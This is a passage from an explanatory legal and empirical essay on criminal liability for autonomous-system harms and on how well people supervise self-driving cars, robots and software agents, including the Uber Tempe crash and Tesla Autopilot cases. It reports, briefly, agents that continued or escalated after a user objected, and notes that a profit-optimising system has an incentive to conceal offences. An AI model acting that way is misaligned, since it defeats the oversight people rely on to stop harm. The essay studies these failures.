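The law can also intervene before anyone dies. AIDP suggests that authorities could order companies to stop dangerous activities, as they already can under workplace safety and environmental law, and that courts could punish disobedience as a last resort. It also suggests that legislators consider criminalising the design, sale or purchase of harmful AI systems, but only where there is a clear and present danger to important interests such as life or liberty. Kızılırmak discusses a possible new endangerment offence for placing dangerous products on the market. Under such rules, an inspector who found that a robot's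 brakes fail in the rain could act before it hit anyone.

None of this helps when a danger first arises after the machine has set off. A supervisor then has an advantage, provided she can stop the machine in time.

The other objection is that courts may punish nobody. A court could find that the engineer did not foresee the manoeuvre, that the company took adequate precautions, and that the remaining risk was permissible. In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, Sachoulidou counts the lack of well-defined standards of care among the main obstacles to convicting anyone of negligence.

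An acquittal is not a failure if everyone took reasonable care. The objection is stronger while standards remain unclear, because a careless company may then escape conviction as easily as a careful one. In the meantime, the people its machines injure bear the loss unless civil law makes the company pay. AIDP recommends licensing, civil remedies and agreements with victims alongside criminal prosecution, partly because it expects convictions to be difficult.

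### Deterring the machine itself

Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor offer a rival answer in their 2024 article on "hard AI crime", a term they take from Abbott and Sarch. Abbott and Sarch use it for cases in which an AI system does something that would be criminal if a person had done it, but no identifiable person can properly be held responsible. Huq writes that Nerantzi and Sartor suggest deterring the system directly. They regard this as separate from traditional criminal law because a system may respond to incentives without deserving blame.

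They describe two kinds of machine. The *machina economicissima* treats legal sanctions as costs and breaks the law if doing so pays. To deter it, the sanction must cancel the expected gain from the offence:

chance of detection × size of the sanction ≥ gain from the offence

Suppose a trading system can make $1 million by manipulating the market, and the authorities detect one such offence in five. If they only take back the $1 million, the system still gains $800,000 on average. To remove the expected profit, the sanction must be at least $5 million. If the system halves the chance of detection, the sanction must rise to $10 million. A system that optimises only for profit therefore has an incentive to hide what it does. Huq also warns that deterring one unlawful strategy may lead the system to find another that regulators have not anticipated.

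Before it acts, the *machina legalis* checks its best option against the applicable prohibitions and discards the option if it would breach one. It does not weigh the disadvantages of breaking the law. Nerantzi and Sartor also consider a hybrid that would never commit the most serious offences and would count minor ones heavily against an option.

Rules of this kind are easier to write for some laws than for others. Bo contrasts a speed limit, which is precise, with the duty to drive carefully, which depends on the circumstances. A trading system could have a rule against placing orders it intends to cancel, but "do not mislead investors" requires much more interpretation.

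AIDP rejects punishing AI, arguing that the threat of punishment would have no effect on a machine because it is unaware of its own existence. This is a good reason not to expect a machine to fear prison, but deterrence may still be possible, since a trading system can include a $5 million loss in its calculations without fear.

The more serious difficulty is that people have to build this responsiveness into the system. An AI system normally has no money of its own, so its owner would pay the $5 million, and the system would take the loss into account only if its developers had designed it to. Someone must also program the prohibitions into a *machina legalis*. A legislature that wanted such machines would have to impose duties on developers and punish those who breached them, much as the advocates of guarantor duties propose.

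Deterrence also works only where the system can recognise that an option is unlawful. A trading system that manipulates a market may be able to do so. But if a robot runs into a pedestrian because it did not detect him, no sanction or prohibition would have made it stop.

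## Can people supervise autonomous systems in time?

A live supervisor can prevent harm only if she notices the danger and reacts in time. Experiments can show how often people manage this. Researchers have long studied drivers of self-driving cars and people who supervise several vehicles or robots at once, and more recently they have tested people who check the work of software agents.

### Taking back control of a car

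*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, nearly all in driving simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself until it gives an alert or an obstacle appears, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average.

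This figure covers everything from noticing the problem to acting on it, so it is directly comparable to the time a supervisor has. In the earlier example, where a car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second, the supervisor had about 1.6 seconds to start braking, so the average driver in these experiments would have been too late. Drivers were quicker in the most urgent situations, at 2.25 seconds on average, but someone who took that long would still hit the obstacle at about 50 km/h. At 10 metres per second, the supervisor would have 5.3 seconds, which is enough for most people.

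Average times to take over ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across groups of drivers. The slowest group had a sixty-second countdown. Drivers who have more time use more of it, for instance to check their mirrors, so the longest times do not show that people need twenty seconds. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average, and drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over.

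Real supervisors may well be slower than these figures suggest. Many participants took over more than once, and they knew they were in a driving experiment. The averages also leave out people who did not react at all, who are the most likely to cause a serious accident. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, so an average cannot show how much time is safe. Fast reactions can also be poor ones, since some hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard. However, participants may have hurried less than they would on a road, because nobody gets hurt in a simulator.

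Alerts help drivers take control sooner. In experiments that compared take-overs with and without an alert, the alert shortened take-over time by 0.58 seconds. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a 64.7% reduction. These estimates are far apart, and both cover only alerts that go off.

### Waiting for something that rarely happens

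A supervisor may watch for hours before anything goes wrong. During long passive monitoring, people get worse at noticing rare events, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Many of the take-over experiments did not record how drowsy the drivers were or how long the car had been driving itself, so they provide little evidence about this effect.

The concern is much older than today's AI. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the experience they need to step in when the machine fails.

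Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment on a related problem. Claude Code is a software agent that writes and runs programs, and it can ask its user to approve each command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with it and, once in each session, replaced an ordinary approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

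Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. The testers were also clicking buttons rather than passively watching, and may have acted out of habit more than tiredness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, supports this reading, suggesting that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

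Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people might check more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so a user who caught three times as many would still miss most of them.

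The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often the check blocks harmless ones.

### Trusting a machine that has already failed

People may also accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called *automation bias*. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues asked volunteers to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back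 of the building, away from the marked door that everyone had come in through. All 26 people followed the robot, including those who had just seen it perform badly.

*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes a test in which 42 volunteers, most of them students, were guided by a robot that a hidden researcher controlled. For some, the robot broke down before the emergency, but people questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

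Htin says that everybody in the experiment followed a robot towards a blocked exit after it had malfunctioned, but only half of the 26 volunteers had seen it fail, and the back exit was open. Following it was therefore more reasonable than Htin suggests. Someone who does not know the building might assume that a guide robot knows a better way out. The volunteers were also not supervisors, and nobody had asked them to look for the robot's mistakes.

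The experiment does show that one failure may not make people cautious for long when they are under pressure. The delivery company could not assume that its supervisor would watch a robot more closely in the afternoon because it had gone wrong in the morning.

### Sriwijaya Air Flight 182

Trained professionals can miss visible warnings too. On 9 January 2021, a Boeing 737-500 crashed into the sea within five minutes of leaving Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. The autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, had gradually pulled back the left engine's lever. The left engine fell to 34% while the right stayed at about 92%, according to TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022).

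The uneven thrust rolled the plane to the left. AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* explains that the pilots had commanded a right turn and believed the plane was making one. A warning sounded when the plane was banking 37 degrees left. The flight recorder stopped less than thirty seconds later, according to Aviacionline's *Pilot error the main cause of the Sriwijaya Air crash*.

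The pilots had very little time to recover from the emergency but longer to prevent it. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, concluded in *Final Report B735 (PK-CLC), en-route, NNW of Jakarta Indonesia, 9 January 2021* (2022) that they had enough time to notice the throttle levers moving apart. The engine readings, the levers and the roll angle could all have alerted them. The report attributes the loss of control to the pilots' inattention to their main flight instruments.

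The investigators thought that confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence to fit what one already believes, and complacency about the automation may have reduced the pilots' monitoring. Htin uses the crash to illustrate the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time, but this fits poorly because the plane had been in the air for less than five minutes. Overreliance on a system that usually works is a likelier cause, since it can affect someone at the very start of a shift.

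The autothrottle also had problems dating back to 2013 that nobody had resolved, and the airline had not adequately trained its pilots to recover from such a roll. The rules allow a 737 to fly with a broken autothrottle because pilots can move the levers by hand. That works only if the pilots know it is broken.

One crash cannot show how often pilots miss such faults, because when a crew notices an uneven throttle and corrects it, there is no accident to investigate.

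### How many errors get past a reviewer

People who approve each action in advance do not have to react within seconds, but they can still miss many actions they should block. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without professional software experience, who supervised a simulated agent through a day of eighteen actions involving things like messages, purchases and private files. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 such actions, or 40%.

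If software makes 100,000 decisions and ten are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors stops six and lets four through. Someone who performed like the testers in Anthropic's study would let through almost nine. Four missed errors might be acceptable if they are wrong parking fines, but not if they are fatal drug doses.

Errors this rare are also harder to catch. At that rate, a supervisor who approved every crossing for the twenty-one robots would encounter an error about once in two full shifts. In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the actions were overreaching, so participants often had reason to be suspicious. A reviewer who almost never sees an error would probably catch fewer than 60% of them.

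Her employer might not notice. Someone who approved all 100,000 decisions without reading them would be right 99,990 times. A reviewer who caught 60% of the errors and raised no false alarms would be right 99,996 times. To tell the two reviewers apart, the employer would have to plant errors, like the staged dangers suggested earlier for the robot supervisor.

A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce the four missed errors to 1.6 on average, but only if the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both rely on the same misleading screen, they may miss the same four.

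### When there is plenty of time

Reviewers miss errors even when nobody is rushing them. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a software agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they moved on only when they were satisfied with the code. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

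Participants were usually confident when they missed a defect, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 misses with a rating. Skill made more difference than experience with AI agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

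A visible failure made participants more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those eleven results came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop is consistent with the behaviour of the volunteers who followed the robot.

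Showing people more of what an agent has done does not necessarily help them supervise it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve technology workers. In one task, an agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the child's price and guessed it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

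In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable. The researchers then built a new display that listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A test with twelve people is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

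Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. A legislature therefore cannot assume that adding a person improves the result. The experiments covered many different tasks, so the average does not show that every reviewer makes a system worse.

### One person, several vehicles

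Someone who supervises several machines has to work out which one needs attention. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell tested this with 24 people, who watched between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles. The participants only had to identify stuck vehicles and pass them to another operator. They did best with five to seven vehicles and could cope with nine for a while. With only three, they tended to intervene unnecessarily. Earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from two to twelve, all far below the twenty-one in the delivery example.

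A person can supervise fewer systems when she must also solve their problems. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), 23 people helped simulated vehicles through roadworks, with up to four vehicles requesting help at once. As the number of requests rose, people missed more of them and left vehicles unattended for longer. They neglected vehicles less when they gave instructions by planning a path than when they used the other methods, so a better control system can somewhat increase the number of vehicles one person can supervise.

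In the experiment reported in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), supervisors mostly did what the vehicle suggested. They intervened 92% of the time when it requested help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. This works well if the vehicle detects when it is in trouble. If it does not, a calm message on the screen may lead the supervisor to leave it alone.

The researchers also removed an amber warning that normally appeared when a vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. People then stepped in more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected them to overlook more problems instead. Bogg and Birrell think the warning had reassured people that the vehicle was aware of its situation.

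These results do not show that one person can prevent collisions while supervising five to seven vehicles. The vehicles in the experiment had already stopped, and those that might need help stood still for an average of 51 seconds. Each trial lasted only fifteen minutes, and with nine vehicles, a situation that might need help came up about once a minute. The experiment therefore did not test whether someone can watch all day and catch a single dangerous turn.

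### Training, better questions and pauses

Practice probably helps. The drivers reacted a second faster on their second attempt, and the programmers fixed 51% of hidden defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, after seeing how their earlier work had done. The programmers may simply have become used to the tasks, since the study had no comparison group without feedback. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that the programmers' confidence hardly changed. After the Sriwijaya crash, Indonesia made detailed training in recovering from such rolls compulsory for all airline pilots. That should help once a plane is out of control, but the crew of Flight 182 first needed to notice the problem with the throttle.

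Asking people fewer and clearer questions may also help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are more willing to disagree with a plan than with a request to run a command.

Many approval requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what would happen. For example, a user who approves running a setup script also approves whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that requests show whether the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings when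 the user cannot.

The case for forced pauses is less certain. Programmers who caught a hidden defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. They also spent more of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But finding and fixing a defect takes time, so the extra minutes may be a result of catching it rather than the cause. None of these experiments made people wait before approving something.

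In Yan's experiment, people who set rules beforehand blocked a share of overreaching actions about 20 percentage points lower than people who were asked to approve each action. The rule-setters chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved most of the overreaching ones. This result is a reason for caution about anticipatory oversight, although one rule for all spending is much cruder than the detailed agenda that Baum and colleagues have in mind.

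### Slow, reversible and well signalled

Bogg and Birrell's stopped vehicles were easy to supervise because waiting another minute rarely hurt anybody, a wrong decision was easy to correct, and the vehicle usually indicated whether it needed help. An agent that asks before making a large payment can be similarly easy to supervise, provided the request is clear and the bank can still cancel the payment.

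A supervisor can fail when even one of these features is missing. A car approaching an obstacle may give a clear alert but leave too little time to react. The hidden defects in the programming tasks were neither urgent nor hard to undo, but most people missed them because nothing drew attention to them.

Software agents sometimes do damage before anyone can object. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a review of incidents, counts 54 in which a more autonomous agent returned control to the user only after a consequential action had begun or finished. In 25 incidents involving less autonomous agents, the agent received the user's objection but carried on or went further. Noticing a problem in time is therefore not enough if the agent decides whether to obey. The stop command should work from outside the agent, for example by cutting off its access to files.

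As users of Claude Code gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to watching and interrupting. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This approach is a sensible use of limited attention if they interrupt at the right moments, but the figures do not show whether they do.

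The delivery company could make its supervisor's job easier in the same way. It could program the robots to stop and call her whenever they are about to leave a marked crossing, and have one colleague answer the calls while another watches the screens. But a robot that did not detect that it was leaving the crossing would not call her.

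## When is a supervisor who fails to intervene guilty?

Careful people miss dangers too, so missing one cannot by itself make a supervisor a criminal. When prosecutors accuse her of causing a death by failing to step in, a court normally has to answer five questions:

1. Did she have a duty to watch the system and intervene?
2. Did she breach that duty?
3. Could she have acted, given what she could see and how much time she had?
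4. Would acting have prevented the death?
5. Was the danger foreseeable?

Countries word these tests differently, and intentional crimes require more than foreseeability. But if the answer to any of the five is no, a charge of negligent homicide will usually fail. In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The crash is a good case for applying the tests because the car's sensors and cameras recorded it in great detail.

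### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software was approaching at about 72 km/h. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if the software failed. Federal accident investigators reconstructed the last six seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

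| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove itself along a bend | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Came out of the bend, 74 metres from the point of impact | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and planned to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identified an imminent collision and held off braking for a second | Still looking down |
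| 1 | Still holding off | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

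By the time the software predicted the collision, the car could have avoided it only by braking harder than Uber allowed. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed the software to wait for a second in such cases and relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene. The software gave her no signal that it was waiting.

### Duty and breach

Vasquez clearly had a duty. Uber required its operators to watch the road and the software, to take over in an emergency, and to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians, and forbids them to watch a screen showing television or other images. (Legislatures disagree about whether a person in a self-driving car is its driver.)

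Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each self-driving car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, who recorded events on a tablet. The defendant therefore had to look away from the road occasionally to do what her employer asked, so the prosecutor was not quite right to tell the judge that she "had one job and one job only" (Newsday, 2023).

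This matters for the second question. If Vasquez had spent those five seconds noting a stopped school bus on the tablet, Herzberg would still have died, but Vasquez could have said that she was doing her job. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records showed that she had not touched it in the nineteen minutes before the crash.

Her phone records showed that she had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time, or nearly eleven minutes in all. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. But her lawyers later said, Newsday reports, that the programme was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on a second phone on her knee.

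A court that believed the lawyers might have judged her less harshly, since an employee may think she is expected to read work messages. But it would still have been hard to describe reading them as keeping watch.

The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a machine less closely when it rarely fails. It also calls her longest look away deliberate. Both descriptions can be true, but a criminal court has to treat them differently. Experiments show that people's attention sometimes drifts even when they are trying to watch a reliable machine, and it would be unfair to punish them for that. But Vasquez chose to start a television programme, although complacency may explain why she felt safe doing so.

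### Could she have acted in time?

When Vasquez looked up, the car was less than 20 metres from Herzberg and would have needed about 22 metres to stop even if she had braked instantly, so she could do almost nothing. If the court considered only the last second, it would have to acquit her.

The court can also consider the supervisor's choice to look down six seconds before the crash, when she could still have chosen otherwise, just as it can blame a drunk driver for choosing to drink. The prosecution must then show what an attentive person in her seat would have seen.

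It was uncertain at first what the driver could have seen. The dashboard video shows Herzberg emerging from the darkness about two seconds before the impact. The attorney of another Arizona county reviewed the case and returned it to the local prosecutor with a letter (Polk, 2019). Polk wrote that the video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen.

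Police had already tested the visibility four days after the crash, at the same time of night. An officer in dark clothes stood in the road with a bicycle, and a colleague in the Volvo could see her from 194 metres away. The test shows that she was visible, but it is weaker evidence of when an ordinary driver would have noticed her, because the colleague was driving at walking pace and looking for her. The NTSB allowed for this, accepting that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car left the bend, 3.9 seconds before the impact.

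### Would it have saved her?

The investigators calculated that Vasquez could have stopped in time if she had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. That limit seems too short. They appear to have subtracted the roughly two seconds the car needed to stop from the time remaining at full speed, but a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time.

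The calculation used earlier for a car at 20 metres per second gives Vasquez longer to react. Police found that the Volvo could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, so its braking distance was 20² ÷ (2 × 9), or about 22 metres. It left the bend 74 metres from the point of impact. That left her 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to react.

Drivers in the take-over experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average to take over. Someone who took that long would have reached Herzberg's position at about 25 km/h instead of 63. A trained operator with a foot already above the brake should have reacted faster. Herzberg was also walking out of the car's path, so even late braking would have given her more time to get clear.

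Volvo's simulations support this. The company modelled what would have happened if its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, had come on 1.4 seconds before the impact. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an obvious interest in the result. But the simulations suggest that Vasquez could probably have saved Herzberg's life by starting to brake as late as 2.5 seconds after the bend.

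A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that watching the road would have prevented the death, so showing that it probably would have may not be enough. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but its job is to prevent accidents, not to decide who is legally at fault.

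### Was the danger foreseeable?

Vasquez knew that pedestrians often crossed in front of the test cars away from crosswalks. She told investigators so, she had completed the same route 73 times, and Uber had trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. She also knew that she was there in case the software failed to cope. She could not have predicted that it would classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, but she did not need to foresee that specific error.

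Herzberg had taken methamphetamine, and she broke the law by crossing where she did. Neither fact makes her death unforeseeable, because careless pedestrians were among the dangers Uber employed Vasquez to watch for.

### The charge and the plea

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, for which she could have gone to prison for eight years. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, which *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (newmobility.news, 2023) quotes as "recklessly endangering another person with a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury". The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed it, the court could reclassify her felony as a misdemeanour.

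Endangerment is a less serious crime, but it requires recklessness, which is more blameworthy than negligence. The prosecution does not have to prove that it caused a death. The plea therefore settled that Vasquez had consciously put someone in danger. It left open whether she had caused Herzberg's death, so no jury had to consider how many seconds an attentive operator would have needed to prevent it.

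This may be the fairest way to treat a supervisor who ignores her screen, because it punishes her for what she controlled and not for bad luck. But a guilty plea is weak evidence of how a court would have answered the five questions, because a defendant may accept a lesser charge to avoid the risk of prison. According to newmobility.news, Vasquez feared what would happen to her in prison.

### Why nobody charged Uber

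Polk's office took over the case because the local prosecutor had worked with Uber. Jones Day (2019) reports that this work was on a public safety campaign. In March 2019, Polk's office found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no further reasons. The NTSB published its findings more than eight months later.

The case against Uber is fairly strong on the last four questions. Uber had switched off the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking because their radar could interfere with its own. After the crash, it solved the interference by changing its radar's frequency. It had removed the second employee so that it could run more test cars. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's.

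Uber could hardly have called the danger unforeseeable. It trained operators to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, but its software did not account for them. In the eleven months to February 2018, it also caught eighteen operators breaking its ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained the others.

Causation is clearest for the emergency braking, given Volvo's simulations. It is less certain that a second employee would have prevented the collision, since that person might have been looking at a laptop when Herzberg stepped into the road. Vasquez would probably have been less inclined to watch television with a colleague beside her, but that is hard to prove.

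The first question is the hardest. No federal standard required a car to have emergency braking, so Uber did not violate one by switching it off. The federal road safety agency only invited companies to submit safety assessments, and Arizona did not examine a company's safety plans before the company began testing. Vasquez's duties were set out in a training manual and a statute, but prosecutors would have had to derive Uber's duties from a general obligation to be careful. They would also have had to show that the company itself had a guilty state of mind, although several people probably made the decisions at different times.

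At the sentencing, Vasquez's lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame. He said the company had made an accident a question of "when", not "if", by putting her in the car alone. Once prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, the company's failings could affect the case only by reducing Vasquez's punishment.

### Drivers who relied on Autopilot

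Vasquez was an employee testing an unfinished product. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla in California with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on when the car ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what Newsday describes as probably the first felony case against a driver using a partly automated system. Riad pleaded no contest and received probation.

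Some of the five questions are easier to answer in Riad's case. He was the driver, so establishing his duty did not require a company manual. A traffic light also stays in one place and is visible from a distance, whereas Herzberg was moving and the software kept reclassifying her. An attentive driver has plenty of time to notice that the car is not slowing for a red light. Because Riad did not contest the charge either, his case provides no more guidance than the Herzberg case on what a court would accept as an excuse.

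In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then sued Tesla in a civil case that went to a jury.

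Tesla has defended such cases by blaming the driver. This succeeded in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In the Benavides case, the victims were bystanders. The driver, McGee, admitted driving unsafely, but Judge Beth Bloom ruled before the trial that this did not automatically make him solely responsible. She gave weight to his evidence that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025).

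The family's lawyers said the car should have had a way to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation came to $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

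Tesla has appealed, and on 9 November 2026 it was still asking the appeal court to set the verdict aside, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could cause accidents, because the car might brake for things that were not there. The plaintiffs reply that the driver was misled about how safe Autopilot was, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

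The civil jury divided responsibility for one death into percentages and made Tesla pay for its share. A criminal court cannot divide guilt this way. It can find two defendants guilty of the same homicide, but it must find each of them either guilty or not guilty.

McGee's trust in Autopilot would also count differently in a criminal trial. It might show that he was not reckless, because he did not believe he was taking a serious risk. It would protect him from a charge of negligence only if a reasonable driver would have trusted the car as much as he did. That is more plausible if the plaintiffs are right that he was misled, but few reasonable drivers would look for a phone on the floor at 100 km/h.

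Punitive damages are the closest a civil court comes to a criminal penalty. If the verdict survives, the Florida jury will have punished Tesla for its part in a death, while the driver settled. Arizona punished the supervisor and did not charge Uber. The difference has much to do with who could bring each case, since the Benavides family could choose to sue Tesla but only a prosecutor could charge Uber.

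### Commanders and machines

Military law has long punished people for failing to prevent crimes they did not commit. In 1945 a military tribunal convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to stop his troops' atrocities. This principle, known as *command responsibility*, is now in Article 28 of the Rome Statute. Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* sets out its three requirements. The commander must have had subordinates under effective control, known or had reason to know about their crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

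For military commanders, Article 28 goes further than "reason to know" and covers those who "should have known". This appeals to lawyers who worry about autonomous weapons. The general rule in Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, and Zamani reads it as excluding recklessness, though others dispute that. A commander who carelessly lets a weapon attack civilians would therefore not be liable under the general rule, but might be under Article 28.

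Suppose an autonomous drone misidentifies an ambulance as an armoured vehicle and destroys it two seconds later. The commander had assigned nobody to watch the drone. The first requirement is not met, because Article 28 holds commanders responsible for crimes their subordinates commit. A drone is not a subordinate in that sense, and it has no state of mind, so it has committed no crime for which anyone else could be responsible.

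The second requirement is also hard to meet. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) discusses an appeal judgment in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croatian officer tried by the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges held that a commander must have had information that put him on notice of crimes, and that knowing about "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. The tribunal's rule was narrower than Article 28, so the International Criminal Court need not follow the judgment. But as Malik and colleagues point out, a machine may act so fast that no warning reaches the commander before the harm is done. A commander who knows that image recognition sometimes fails does not necessarily know that a particular drone is about to attack an ambulance.

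The third requirement assumes that the commander can investigate and punish the culprit. An army can ground a drone or retrain its software, but neither is a punishment.

The commander's knowledge is easier to establish after the first mistake. If she hears about the ambulance at noon and sends the same drone out again at one o'clock, she has been warned. But her decision to launch it again is then a more natural basis for a charge than her failure to control a subordinate.

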